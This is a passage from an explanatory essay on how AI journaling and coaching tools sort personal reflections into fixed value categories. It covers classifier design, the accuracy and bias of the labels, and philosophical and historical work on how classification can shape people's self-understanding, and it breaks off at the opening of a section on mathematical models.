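# How Fixed Categories in AI Labelling of Personal Reflections May Shape What People Notice and Believe

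## How AI systems sort personal reflections into fixed categories

Some journaling apps, coaching tools and research systems use AI to process what people write about their own lives. The software assigns each passage to one or more categories from a list, for example of values or emotions, which the designers fix in advance. Based on the result, it then shows the writer something such as a chart of what seems to matter to her, a weekly summary or a suggested question for the next day. This kind of list, often with relations among its entries, is called a taxonomy. A category that a person or a model assigns to a text or its author is called a label.

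Taxonomies of human concerns are much older than AI. Psychologists built several of the best-known ones for questionnaires, where a researcher scored the answers and the respondent might never see the score. A language model can apply the same categories to private writing, sentence by sentence, at very little cost, and the writer can see the results within seconds. It is still unclear whether this changes what people notice about their lives or believe about themselves. The answer depends partly on mundane details, such as what the software does with a sentence that fits no category.

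### From a sentence to a profile

Suppose someone writes in a journal, "I turned down the promotion so I could keep Sunday dinners with my mother." A typical system processes this sentence in five steps.

The system first splits the entry into units, usually sentences, which loses context. If the next line of the journal is "The job sounded dull anyway", a system that labels each sentence alone will treat the dinners as the whole reason. *Overview of Touché 2024* (Kiesel, Çöltekin and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition for value-labelling software in which only one team also gave its model the preceding sentences. That team won, although the extra context may not be the only reason.

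The system then assigns categories to each unit and adds up the labels. For example, the writer might produce forty sentences in a month, twelve of which receive one label each: six for caring, three for achievement and three for security. The totals form a value profile, a set of scores for how strongly a person holds or expresses each value in the taxonomy. How strongly she expresses a value can differ a good deal from how strongly she holds it, because twelve sentences from a busy month at home may reveal little about what she wants from life.

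The system then displays the profile, perhaps as "50% caring", which means six of the twelve labels and leaves out the 28 unlabelled sentences. Value Faces and VAPT are research tools that show people AI-made profiles of this general kind. Finally, a recommender, meaning a system that chooses which items, prompts or ideas a person sees next, uses the profile to pick tomorrow's question or a reading. If it picks "When did you last put family first?", the answer will probably be about family and raise the caring score. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's output changes the behaviour it later learns from.

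Commercial products offer at least parts of this sequence. *AI Journaling Apps*, a guide by the app maker Reflection, explains that a user of its app writes an entry and can then request a summary, a follow-up question or a "pattern scan". The app sends the chosen text to a model provider, and over time it connects themes, triggers and values across the journal. The guide also suggests an annual review in which users ask for their "most referenced values". It mentions no fixed list of values, so the model may be free to choose its own words, and the worries about fixed lists would then apply less directly.

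### Prompts, classifiers and nearest matches

Designers usually assign categories in one of three ways, and the choice largely settles what becomes of text that fits nothing on the list.

The simplest method is to prompt a language model with the category names and definitions. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, gave models 19 values with one-line definitions and told them to return either a list of names or the word NONE. The prompt in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) instead asks for a separate rating of each value from 1 to 6, so a sentence can score low on everything. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, asked models to rank the three best-fitting values out of ten, with no option to decline, so even "The bus was late again" would be assigned three values. While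 building their test set, however, they gave one model a "none" option, and it chose "none" for 12 to 31% of texts, depending on which value another model had assigned.

To train a classifier, people label thousands of sentences with the values they express, and the model learns to output a probability for each value. The designers then set a threshold, and a sentence gets no label if all its probabilities fall below it. Yeste and Rosso trained such classifiers on about 45,000 sentences from news articles and party manifestos and set the threshold at 0.18. The human labellers found no value in roughly half of these sentences, so a classifier that always assigned one would be wrong about half the time, even if it never confused one value with another.

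A third method uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, built so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The software embeds the journal sentence and each category definition, then picks the category whose definition is nearest. It always picks one, even if the match is poor, unless the designers set a minimum similarity. Yeste and Rosso used nearest matching to fetch entries from a small store of definitions and guidance, as background for another model. The search returned two entries for every sentence, and these fitted the human labels 41% of the time, compared with about 19% by chance. They did not intend the search to work as a labeller, so the figure is only a rough guide to how well one would perform.

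The place for whatever fits none of the named categories, often called "other" or "none", is the residual category. A system can have one on paper and still lose it in the arithmetic. Many models convert raw scores into shares that sum to one, using the softmax formula, in which the share of category *k* is exp(*s*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all the categories. Here are invented scores for two sentences and three values:

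| | Benevolence | Achievement | Hedonism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion sentence, raw score | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| "The bus was late again", raw score | −3 | −5 | −6 |
| Share of the total, either sentence | 84% | 11% | 4% |
| Separate probability, promotion sentence | 88% | 50% | 27% |
| Separate probability, bus sentence | 5% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The bus sentence scores five points lower than the other sentence on every value. Lowering every score by five divides every exponential by about 148, and this shared factor cancels when the exponentials are converted to percentages. Both sentences therefore come out as "84% benevolence". Computing a separate probability from each score preserves the difference. A profile can hide a similar difference, because percentages that add up to 100 make a month with two relevant sentences look like a month with sixty.

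### The same sentence under five lists

In psychology, a value is a broad aim a person treats as important across situations, such as security or independence. The American psychologist Milton Rokeach thought that everyone has the same 36 values but ranks them differently. Steinert (2023) explains in *Psychology and Value* that 18 of these are "terminal" values, which name desirable end states such as self-respect or pleasure, and 18 are "instrumental" values, which name ways of behaving such as politeness or courage. The promotion sentence would probably go under family security, one of the terminal values.

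Shalom Schwartz built on Rokeach's work and reduced the list to ten values in four groups. Openness to change covers self-direction, stimulation and, on most accounts, hedonism. Self-enhancement covers achievement and power. Conservation covers security, conformity and tradition. Self-transcendence covers benevolence, which is concern for the welfare of people close to you, and universalism, which extends that concern to everyone and to nature. Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle, where neighbours share a motive and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. On this list, the sentence most likely fits under benevolence, with tradition a fair second because of the Sunday dinners.

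In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided his circle of basic human values into nineteen values, splitting benevolence into caring and dependability. If a writer says she stayed for her mother, a labeller using these categories has to decide whether she stayed out of love or because her mother counts on her, even though the sentence doesn't make the reason clear.

*ValuesML* (Scharfbillig, Reitis-Münstermann and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Schwartz's broad motivational goals with the moral intuitions in moral foundations theory, such as care, fairness and loyalty, which people typically feel when they think someone has violated them. Under moral foundations theory, loyalty is the natural label for the reflection, and the promotion gets no label because no foundation corresponds to ambition.

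Cognitive therapy supplies a different kind of list. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck described habitual errors in the thinking of depressed patients, and later self-help books turned them into lists of "thinking traps", such as all-or-nothing thinking, mind reading, fortune telling and "should" statements. A sensible labeller would find no trap in the promotion sentence, but one that has to choose a trap could pick all-or-nothing thinking (the job or the dinners, with no third option) or fortune telling (she assumes the new job would have taken her Sundays).

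| List | Plausible label | What the sentence seems to be about |
|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's 36 values | Family security | Looking after the family |
| Schwartz's ten | Benevolence | Close relationships ahead of status |
| Schwartz's nineteen | Benevolence: caring, or dependability | Affection, or being someone others can rely on |
| Moral foundations | Loyalty | Standing by one's own |
| Thinking traps | None, or all-or-nothing thinking | Possibly a mistake in reasoning |

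These labels are hand-made illustrations, and another reader could defend different ones. The labels from four of the lists describe the writer's decision as an expression of something she cares about, but the label in the last row, from a thinking-trap list with no usable "none" option, describes it as something to correct.

### Where values enter a taxonomy

A taxonomy is value-laden when it favours some views of what matters. It can do this through what its designers include, how finely they divide it, what they call the categories, and which categories they present as opposites.

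The most obvious way a fixed list shapes labelling is through which categories it includes. Rokeach's list includes true friendship but Schwartz's ten values do not, so a system using Schwartz's list has to put friendship under another value, presumably benevolence. In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), five language models labelled survey questions with Schwartz's values, and all five chose stimulation and conformity for a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life. The study treats unanimous agreement as the highest level of confidence, but it seems more likely that the agreement reflects a shared bias. Anyone profiled with those labels would score higher on conformity for saying that friends are important to them. A category can also be on the list but go undetected. In the competition described by Kiesel and colleagues, humility was so rare in the data that one team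 left it out of training, and the winning system scored zero on it. Users of such a tool would never see humility in their profile, and they couldn't tell whether the tool had missed it or they weren't humble.

The number of value categories is partly arbitrary, even according to the theory behind them. *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025) quotes Schwartz and co-authors comparing the circle of values to the continuum of colours, which has no natural divisions. The choice of categories still affects how a reflection is labelled. When Scharfbillig and colleagues merged their nineteen values back into ten, humility went into conformity, and "face" (concern for one's public image) went into power. So if our writer adds "I don't need the title", the label for her remark changes from humility to conformity when the shorter list is used. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Analysis of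 Values, Agendas, and Observations in Corpora* (2024) describes software that instead extracts values from the text before anyone supplies a list. Those values still have to be grouped and named, but the model does it.

Category names matter both to how a model assigns labels and to how people read them. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* includes a rule that merely mentioning "benevolence" or "security" must not raise a score, apparently to stop a model from just matching words. For readers, Epstein and colleagues used everyday terms such as "equality" and "independent thinking" in place of the technical names "universalism: concern" and "self-direction: thought". People would probably react differently to a high score for "conformity" than to the same score for "respect", even if the labelling were identical.

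Bardi, Lee and colleagues point out in *The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* that values on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle conflict because they often recommend opposite actions, not because they are antonyms. If your boss asks for something you object to, complying serves conformity and refusing serves self-direction. This is a tendency across many people and situations. A particular person may badly want both things at once, and that may be why she is writing in a journal.

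Software can strengthen this tendency. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, added a step that rewards a classifier for assigning neighbouring values together and penalises it for assigning opposed ones, such as "achievement" and "benevolence: caring". Suppose the promotion sentence clears the threshold for caring by 1.5 points and for achievement by 0.15, in the log-odds units the method uses. Ordinary thresholding would report both. With the 0.2 penalty for an opposed pair, the two labels together score 1.5 + 0.15 − 0.2 = 1.45, less than caring alone, so the method drops achievement. The output then describes a woman who cares for her mother, with no sign that she gave anything up. In tests, the step changed the labels of only about 2.5% of sentences, so its practical effect was small, but Yeste and Rosso warn that a badly specified circle of values could suppress genuine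 conflict.

### How often the labels match human judgement

Researchers score labelling software by comparing its labels with those people assigned. The usual measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the software's labels that people also gave, and recall is the share of people's labels that the software found. F1 is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

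The longest-running comparison comes from ValueEval, a series of competitions in which teams' systems label the same texts with Schwartz's refined values. Kiesel and colleagues report that the best macro-F1 was 0.56 in 2023, when the texts were mostly short arguments, and 0.39 in 2024, when they were news articles and manifestos in nine languages. Random guessing scored 0.06. The organisers also ran the 2023 winner on the 2024 texts without retraining it, and its score fell to 0.20, below a simple baseline trained on the new texts. None of these benchmarks uses diaries, and that drop is a reason to expect a tool built on one kind of writing to do worse on another.

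Results from 2026 are mixed, partly because the tests differ. Yeste and Rosso's *Beyond Independent Labels* reports scores on the 2024 data of 0.29 for a trained classifier and 0.24 for Qwen2.5-72B, a prompted language model from 2024. Chetvergov and colleagues set an easier task, choosing one of ten labels for short Russian texts on which two other models had already agreed. Twenty language models chose the expected value 68% of the time on average, and the best did so 86% of the time. The expected value was among the top three guesses 89% of the time. Stronger models may well do better.

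The errors are systematic, which is worse for a profile than random noise. In the Russian test, the models mislabelled universalism as benevolence in 29.5% of cases and made the reverse error in 2.9%. They mislabelled tradition as conformity in 13.7% of cases and made the reverse error in 2.3%. The researchers describe this as inherited practice becoming obedience, and entries about Sunday dinners are at risk of it. One model mislabelled universalism as benevolence 80% of the time, so changing the model behind an app could suddenly change a user's profile. Random errors tend to average out over a year of entries, but these would not. When Chetvergov and colleagues added the labels up into Schwartz's four groups, conservation came out three percentage points too low and openness to change about five too high.

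Even a correct label can mislead if nobody records the writer's stance. The labelling rules in *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) count "I never went to church" as expressing tradition because the sentence is about tradition, even though it goes against it. A separate step records whether the stance is positive or negative. ValueEval similarly distinguishes between values attained and values constrained, and the best 2024 systems made this distinction correctly fairly often, with an F1 of 0.83. Both of Yeste and Rosso's studies drop the distinction, which is reasonable if the question is only whether a value is present. In a personal profile, however, dropping it would make our writer seem to have expressed support for achievement when she described refusing a promotion.

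People often disagree about which values a text expresses, so it is unclear how well any system could do. In the Russian study, two trained annotators chose the same value for 62% of the texts. Scharfbillig and colleagues used 66 annotators with research experience in values, trained them with graded exercises and held regular meetings about hard cases. They also selected texts that were likely to contain values. Agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was still only 0.55 for ten values and 0.49 for nineteen, below the 0.667 that researchers commonly ask for. It ranged from 0.37 among the German annotators to 0.70 among the Greek ones.

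Epstein and colleagues had 1,079 ordinary Americans rate social media posts for all nineteen values, then compared how each pair of raters ranked the values in the same post. The average rank correlation was 0.20, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. The average between people and an off-the-shelf GPT-4o was 0.17. These figures understate agreement, because most posts score zero on most values and a small difference changes the whole ranking. For eight of the nineteen values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly raters held the value predicted how readily they saw it in other people's posts.

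The software can look good when compared with a single human rater. After further training on posts that people agreed about, GPT-4o's correlation with individual raters was 0.29. A labeller in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), tested on posts from the same collection, had a typical error of 1.45 points from the average rating, compared with 1.74 for a typical human rater. But an average of strangers' ratings is an odd standard for a diary. The raters in these studies judged text that other people had written, and nobody asked the writers what they had meant. The person who wrote the promotion sentence knows whether the job was dull. Yeste and Rosso say that a label of this kind is no evidence that a person holds a value, but a tool that shows someone "your values" uses the label as evidence of what that person values.

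### Noticing, believing and lasting change

If the app labels the sentence "caring" anyway and shows the writer the label, she might later notice more of the times she looks after someone and fewer of the times she wanted the bigger job. An experiment can test this possible effect on attention by giving people different lists of categories, or no list, and comparing what they later see, remember or write down.

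She might also come to believe that she is a caring person who never wanted much from work. But people can notice a category and still reject it as a description of themselves. If she is asked to rate how "caring" she is, her answer may only show that she has picked up the app's vocabulary. Her choices, or her answers to questions that avoid the app's terms, would be better evidence of what she believes.

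People's values change somewhat even without an app. Bardi and colleagues cite correlations between repeated value questionnaires of around 0.90 over a month and 0.60 over two years, in people with no particular life changes. A two-year study of whether a journal app's effects last therefore needs a comparison group to separate those effects from ordinary drift. It also needs a measure of users' preferences other than the app's own chart. Her caring score could climb from 50% to 70% because many of the prompts were about family, or because the company switched models, even if what she wants had not changed and she would still take the next promotion.

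## What philosophy and the history of classification say

Philosophers and historians have long argued that sorting people into categories can change them. Their examples come from psychiatric clinics, news websites, law schools and libraries, where a category often has consequences that a chart in an app does not. The arguments are still useful here because they break the vague idea that "labels shape people" into steps, some of which have much better support than others.

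### Hacking's looping effect

The philosopher Ian Hacking thought that people often change once experts have classified them, so that the classification stops fitting and the experts have to revise it. He called this the looping effect. One of his main examples, retold in *Kinds of People* (Hacking, 2006), is multiple personality. Around 1970 a few psychiatrists began to diagnose it, and more and more unhappy people turned up with the expected symptoms. At first each patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, psychiatrists regarded large numbers as standard, and therapists were working to draw out more. They also came to attribute the condition to forgotten sexual abuse in childhood, and patients began to report memories of such abuse. In 1986 Hacking wrote that there could never be bars for people with split personalities, as there were for gay people, but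 in 1991 he visited one. Psychiatrists later renamed the condition dissociative identity disorder and stopped expecting patients to have wholly separate personalities, and patients no longer presented with them.

Hacking's *Mad Travelers* (1998) traces the rise and decline of fugue, a diagnosis given to people who travelled compulsively. In the 1880s a Bordeaux gas fitter named Albert Dadas kept walking away from his home and job in a kind of trance, once getting as far as Moscow, and could give a full account of his journeys only under hypnosis. His doctor published the case in 1887, other French doctors soon found similar patients, and by about 1910 the diagnosis had nearly disappeared. Hacking argued that a disorder like this needs a niche, a set of medical and social conditions that support it. Doctors could place fugue alongside hysteria and epilepsy. Tourism had made travel glamorous,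 while the authorities feared vagrants. Police and army officers checked men's papers, so they noticed the ones who wandered off. Britain and the United States, which had no peacetime conscription, had few fugue patients.

Both histories suggest that a name by itself has little effect on people. Hacking lists five things that interact: the classification, the people it covers, institutions such as clinics and talk shows, a body of supposed knowledge, and experts. A journaling app that labels someone "caring" supplies a classification, but no clinic, support group or doctor who expects her to become more caring. Lists of thinking traps are closer to Hacking's cases, since therapists teach them and patients practise spotting the traps.

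Tsou (2025), in *Hacking on Looping Effects and Kinds of People*, reconstructs the general argument roughly like this:

1. People know how others classify them, and they respond to it.
2. Classifying people therefore changes their experience and behaviour.
3. Those changes force experts to revise the classification.
4. So the categories of the human sciences never hold still.

Tsou accepts that classification changes people but denies that the classification must then change too. A diagnosis of depression may alter how a patient sees every bad morning, while the criteria for depression can stay the same. A category needs revising only if many of the people in it change in the same way. Tsou agrees that this happened with hysteria and multiple personality, but thinks it is much rarer than Hacking implied. He also concedes that Hacking's early work was more guarded, and by 2006 Hacking had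 rejected the idea that human categories form a distinct class.

Cooper (2004), in *Why Hacking is wrong about human kinds*, asks whether only people change as a result of being classified. Growers keep marijuana in attics and wardrobes because the law classifies it as illegal, and the plants look different as a result. Sheep and pigs have changed shape because breeders chose animals that judges had classed as best in show. Hacking's answer was that people, unlike plants and animals, know about their labels. Cooper grants this but argues that responding in a distinctive way doesn't stop something from being a natural kind, since only bacteria respond to antibiotics and they are still considered one.

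For journaling, the metaphysics matters less than Cooper's distinction between a change in a person and a change in how viewers see her. If a woman slims after seeing pictures of an ideal figure, an idea has changed her. If an early Miss World now looks plump in an old photograph, only the viewers have changed. The journal writer who turned down a promotion to keep Sunday dinners with her mother might respond to a "caring" label by spending more time with her mother. Or the label could leave her as she was and change only how her old entries look to her.

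Looping doesn't quite describe an app's fixed list, because designers don't normally revise the list when users change, so the influence runs mostly from the list to the users. But Laimann points out in *Capricious Kinds* that feedback can make a category more stable as well as less. If users pick up the app's vocabulary and start writing about "security" and "achievement", the labels will fit their entries better each month, and the company could easily take this as proof that it had chosen the right list.

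The evidence for looping is historical, so the label's effect is hard to isolate. The London Review of Books' *Laying out the Moods*, a review of Hacking's book on multiple personality, mentions two rival explanations: therapists committed to the diagnosis were manipulating suggestible patients, or an old disease had developed a new symptom. Rising case numbers are also inconclusive. In the London Review of Books' *Making Up People*, Hacking notes that an early British survey found autism in 4.5 of every 10,000 children and American surveys in 2006 found it in 57. Researchers disagreed about how much of the rise came from wider definitions and closer attention.

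Hacking still thought that something real had changed for adults with milder forms of autism. Such people existed in 1950, but they could not think of themselves as high-functioning autistic people or live as such among others. If he is right, a label can change how people understand themselves even when they already had the traits it names.

### Menus as claims about the reader

Alfano, Carter and Cheong (2018), in *Technological Seduction and Self-Radicalization*, describe how website categories can influence people less overtly than a doctor's face-to-face diagnosis does. They wanted to explain how people drift into extremism online, and part of their answer is what they call top-down technological seduction. A website's designers arrange its menus and categories in a way that invites users to accept that their own thinking is arranged the same way.

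Alfano and colleagues' simplest example is the American political site The Daily Caller. In August 2017, hovering over "The Issues" on its main page brought up three choices: defense, education and energy. A reader who clicked on "defense" had made a real choice, but she might not have noticed that health, for example, was missing. They connect this with the habit of treating whatever is in front of us as all there is, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman described. If she then clicked on the first story, she would be reading about an army howitzer with "covfefe" stamped on its gun within seconds of wondering about "issues".

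In their account, seduction has four steps. One person conveys "I know what you're thinking", the other agrees, the first proposes that they do something, and the second goes along with it. A menu cannot mean anything by itself, so the claim is that its design can have the same effect as the first step.

| Step | In the news example | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Someone claims to know your thoughts | The site presents three topics as "The Issues" | The researchers recorded the menu. Treating it as a claim about the reader's mind is their interpretation |
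| You agree | The reader starts to sort the news the same way | An argument from general psychology, with no data on readers |
| They propose an action | An article argues against electing Hillary Clinton, building on earlier stories that linked her with crime | One article from another site, Breitbart |
| You go along with it | The reader votes accordingly | The researchers think this very likely for some voters, but did not measure it |

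The only data Alfano and colleagues collected themselves are maps of the topic tags that three news organisations used in 2016, showing which tags tended to appear together. The maps show that regular readers of Breitbart saw a different selection of topics from regular readers of the Huffington Post or NPR. For example, Breitbart had a "Black Crime" tag and no "White Crime" tag. But the maps only describe articles, so they can't show whether reading a site changed what people believed. Somebody who already associates immigration with crime may choose Breitbart for that reason. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to test readers before and after they started using the site.

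A journaling app fits the opening step better than a news site does. The Daily Caller's menu only implies what its readers care about, whereas an app's chart headed "What matters to you" lists it explicitly, and a prompt such as "When did you last put family first?" then suggests something to do. Agreement is still the doubtful step, but it is not obviously a mistake. Alfano and colleagues note that people often find out what they think by hearing someone else put it into words, so a user who agrees with an accurate label may simply be learning something.

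### When a score replaces a value

C. Thi Nguyen's *Value Capture* (2024) concerns people who accept a ready-made description of what matters and then live by it. It opens with a couple who skipped operas and dinners on a European holiday to reach the step targets on their Fitbits. Nguyen defines value capture as what happens when a person has values that are rich, subtle or still forming, her surroundings provide an explicit version of one of them, usually simplified or quantified, and this version, unmodified, comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of life. Using a step count as a proxy for health does not qualify, as long as she occasionally checks whether it is making her healthier and drops it if not.

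Nguyen's most detailed evidence comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied American law schools after *US News & World Report* began to rank them. Before the rankings, applicants had to ask what they wanted from a legal education, since some schools suited future corporate lawyers and others suited activists. Espeland and Sauder looked at applicants' online discussions and found that most now used the rankings as their guide. This is decent evidence about how people choose but weaker evidence about what they value, because employers look at rankings too, and Nguyen acknowledges that some applicants were only responding to incentives. The United Nations' Human Development Index is a better example for his argument, because governments came to care a great deal about their positions on it even though no concrete reward depended on them and the committee behind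 the index had warned loudly that it was a gross oversimplification.

Nguyen's account of why capture would be harmful follows the philosopher Elijah Millgram in holding that people discover which goals suit them by living with them and noticing whether they feel absorbed or bored. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb rock routes of increasing difficulty, and flourished once he aimed for elegant movement instead. Large institutions, however, need measures that mean the same thing everywhere, so they remove personal detail and fix the definitions. Someone who adopts such a measure unchanged stops adjusting her goals to her own experience, and will probably end up with goals that suit her less well.

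The argument's weakest assumption is that people would make these adjustments if left alone. Many people never examine their goals, and a crude public standard might be an improvement for them. Nguyen allows for this, since he sees capture as a trade-off whose downsides people tend to overlook, rather than as always wrong.

A value profile simplifies and quantifies something rich, but it is less clear that it would come to dominate anyone's reasoning. A Fitbit user can always try for more steps, but someone whose profile reads "50% caring" has no obvious target, and raising that share means lowering another. An app that added goals or streaks would be much closer to a Fitbit. Nguyen also describes a kind of capture that a values questionnaire could miss. An academic may still say she cares about truth while judging each article by its citations. Similarly, the journal writer could describe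 her values as she did before but use the chart to decide whether she had been a good daughter that month.

Letting users choose the categories together would help only partly. Nguyen gives a lightly fictionalised example in which humanities staff at his university agreed on two goals for defending their departments: numbers of posts and racial diversity. He wanted to include creativity, but the group had no way to track it over the years. A list that thousands of users had voted on could leave out personal meanings for the same reason.

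### Experiences without a name

A list of categories sometimes lacks the concept a person needs. The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term "hermeneutical injustice" for cases where prejudice has left a gap in a society's shared concepts, so that some people cannot make sense of an important part of their experience. Her example is Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University in the 1970s to escape a professor's unwanted advances. When she claimed unemployment benefit, she had to state why she had left. She had no name for what had happened, said her reasons were personal, and lost the claim. Wood later spoke to Lin Farley, who had heard similar stories from students in her Cornell seminar. Discussions among these women produced the term "sexual harassment".

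Milano and Prunkl (2025), in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, argue that profiling can keep such gaps open. They reason that people form new concepts by comparing experiences, but personalised systems show each person something different and hide what everyone else sees. This condition, which they call epistemic fragmentation, makes it harder for people to come up with a new concept, get others to adopt it, or recognise that an existing one applies to them. Milano and Prunkl conclude that this is an injustice because biased algorithms do most harm to groups that are already disadvantaged.

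Milano and Prunkl cite a 2015 study which found that setting a user's gender to female in Google's ad settings led to fewer adverts for highly paid jobs. A woman looking at her own screen could not have noticed this. The study supports the claim that profiling hides patterns, but it does not show that people with a shared feed would have spotted them. They also agree that the internet has made it far easier for isolated people to find each other. Diaries were private long before profiling existed, and a fixed list might even help its users compare notes, since two people who both score high on "conformity" have a word in common.

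The risk is greater when two people share an experience that the list does not name. Suppose Wood had kept a journal in an app that used Schwartz's ten values. The app might have labelled one entry "security", because she feared for her job, and the next "self-direction", because she wanted to be left alone. It could have given different labels to the entries of another woman with the same problem. Neither would have seen that they shared the problem, or that the app had no word for it.

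Wood's "personal reasons" worked as a residual category, a subject that Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examine in *Sorting Things Out* (1999). They studied the International Classification of Diseases, which doctors around the world use to record causes of death, and which contains many categories for "other" cases. They saw a use for these, because a doctor who is unsure can choose "other" and avoid a false impression of precision. But a hurried doctor will overuse "other", and nobody can then tell those cases apart, just as Wood's record didn't distinguish her from someone who had left work to move house.

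A residual category can also cause much greater harm. Bowker and Star describe apartheid South Africa, where the law defined a "coloured" person as someone who was neither white nor "native", and other laws restricted where these people could live and whom they could marry.

A "none" option therefore solves only part of the problem for a labelling system, because someone also has to look at the entries placed there. If hundreds of entries are labelled "none" and many of them describe the same thing, an attentive reader may notice a missing category. A system that always assigns the nearest match spreads these entries among the named values, where nobody will look for them. With private journals, there is a trade-off between finding missing categories and protecting privacy, because a person or a program has to read what users thought nobody would see.

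### A diagnosis and a library heading

People have sometimes forced the owners of a classification to change it. The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder from the first edition of its diagnostic manual in 1952. In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study of 30 gay and 30 straight men in which experts could not tell from psychological test results which men were gay. Gay activists began disrupting the association's meetings in 1970, and in December 1973 its trustees voted to remove the diagnosis. Robert Spitzer, the psychiatrist who drafted the change, argued that a mental disorder must regularly cause distress or impair social functioning, and that homosexuality did not meet this standard. Opponents forced a membership vote in 1974, and 58% of those voting backed the trustees.

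The manual kept a diagnosis for gay people who were distressed about being gay, under two successive names, until 1987. It then listed such distress until 2013 as an example under "sexual disorder not otherwise specified", a residual category.

Hacking calls this the famous case of people taking back control of their own classification. It is good evidence that a scheme can contain a value judgement that its users mistake for a medical fact. Hooker's results mattered, but the psychiatrists also disagreed about what should count as a disorder, which no test alone could settle.

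We can learn much less from the episode about how the diagnosis affected what gay people believed about themselves. Many rejected it, so people can evidently live under an official label without accepting it. Others spent years in treatment trying to become straight, but employers, churches and their own families had also told them that something was wrong with being gay. The gay rights movement helped bring about the revision, so if gay people later thought better of themselves, the movement rather than the revision could be the reason.

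A smaller case comes from American libraries, which catalogue books under subject headings that the Library of Congress maintains. For decades, books about undocumented immigrants went under "Illegal aliens" or an earlier version of the phrase. In 2014 students at Dartmouth College, working with librarians there, asked the Library to change the heading. The Library declined at first, but announced in 2016 that it would switch to "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration". Republicans in Congress objected and the change stalled. In November 2021 the Library replaced the heading with two, "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration".

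Both sides clearly thought that the name of a category matters. That is a reason to take the idea seriously, but it doesn't show that the heading changed what anyone who searched the catalogue thought about immigrants. A subject heading describes books, not the person looking for them, and an undocumented student might find it insulting without changing her view of herself. The dispute is more instructive about the procedure for changing a category. The change took seven years even though the students could see the heading, find out who was responsible for it and submit a proposal, whereas users of an app may not know that it has a list of categories.

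### The case for labels

An obvious reply to these worries is that people classify all the time. The journal writer had already sorted her experience before any software touched it. Calling a change of job a "promotion" presents it as a step up, and calling a series of meals "Sunday dinners" makes them a tradition. She learned such words from her parents, her friends and books, and they are as value-laden as anything on Schwartz's list. A friend who tells her "You've always been the caring one" is labelling her too, probably with more effect than the app.

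Nguyen agrees that nobody invents her values from nothing. Marin (2025) goes further in *Becoming oneself online*, pointing out that every environment influences the people who live in it and that, on some theories, the environment is part of the self. So an app's influence on its users cannot by itself be an objection to the app.

Designers would still influence users if they offered no menu of categories. Alfano and colleagues accept this point, which they take from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. A supermarket has to put something near the front, and even if the staff stock the shelves at random, customers will buy more of whatever is there. A journaling app without categories still has to ask a question or show a blank page, and a blank page favours people who already have words for what they feel. Critics of one menu therefore have to compare it with another.

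A new word can let people understand what has happened to them. This reply comes from the critics' own example, and it is the one I find hardest to answer.

Wood was worse off without a label. Women created the term "sexual harassment" from their own experiences, but it can also help people who received it ready-made, as most of its users today did. Milano and Prunkl discuss a character in the television series *Sex Education* who cannot make sense of an assault on a bus until her friends help her see that a familiar concept applies to her. A list of values could do something similar on a small scale. If someone is baffled by her constant quarrels with a reasonable boss, seeing her reflections labelled "self-direction" week after week might help her precisely by making her notice that she dislikes being supervised at all.

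### What a machine-applied list adds

People can challenge ordinary words as they use them. If a friend calls the journal writer caring, she can answer, "It's more that I owe her", and the friend may choose a different word next time. An app with a fixed list might let her delete the label, but it has no label for owing somebody, and the same labels will be available for her next entry. Nguyen compares this lack of fine control to a software licence, which people can accept or refuse but cannot edit.

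Software can also keep applying the same categories, with the same systematic mistakes, to all its users for years, whereas friends comment only now and then, and different friends notice different things.

Numbers make a label seem more authoritative. Nguyen cites research showing that people are more inclined to believe information they can process easily, and suggests this is one reason they trust figures more than they should. "50% caring" looks more like a measurement than "You seem mostly caring", which sounds like an opinion. More is at stake when other people rely on the figure. *Automated opioid risk scores* examines software that predicts which American patients are likely to misuse opioids, and argues that the software can wrong people in the way Fricker described. Less is at stake with a private journal, unless an employer or insurer obtains the profile.

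Alfano and colleagues also note that although a small town with one Protestant and one Catholic school gives parents few choices, nobody adjusts those choices to what each family did the day before. Online, by contrast, the designer's fixed categories combine with predictions based on the user's own behaviour, and notifications and automatic suggestions remove most of the effort of following them. The feedback loop in a journaling app can work the same way.

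These are differences of degree, and some don't depend on the list being fixed. Horoscopes and personality tests also use closed lists, and people put their personality types in dating profiles. A language model that described each entry in its own words would avoid the closed list but could still seem authoritative and influence later prompts. Marin notes that there is still very little research on how online platforms change people's values. A direct test would use the same model to give one group of journal writers labels from a fixed list and another group free descriptions, while a third group received nothing. Psychologists have already tested parts of this by giving people lists of categories and by telling them what kind of person they are.

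## Mathematical models of labels, recommendations and changing preferences

A mathematical model can show which assumptions are enough to make an imaginary person's preferences drift, and how fast, but not whether real people's preferences drift. Models can still help clarify disagreements. Two people who disagree about whether a journaling app would narrow its users' interests may find, for example, that they disagree about how strongly old preferences pull a person back. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), a review of research on recommenders, similarly describes simulations as able to reveal long-term effects that short evaluations miss, but based on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation.

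### How repeated suggestions can narrow a preference

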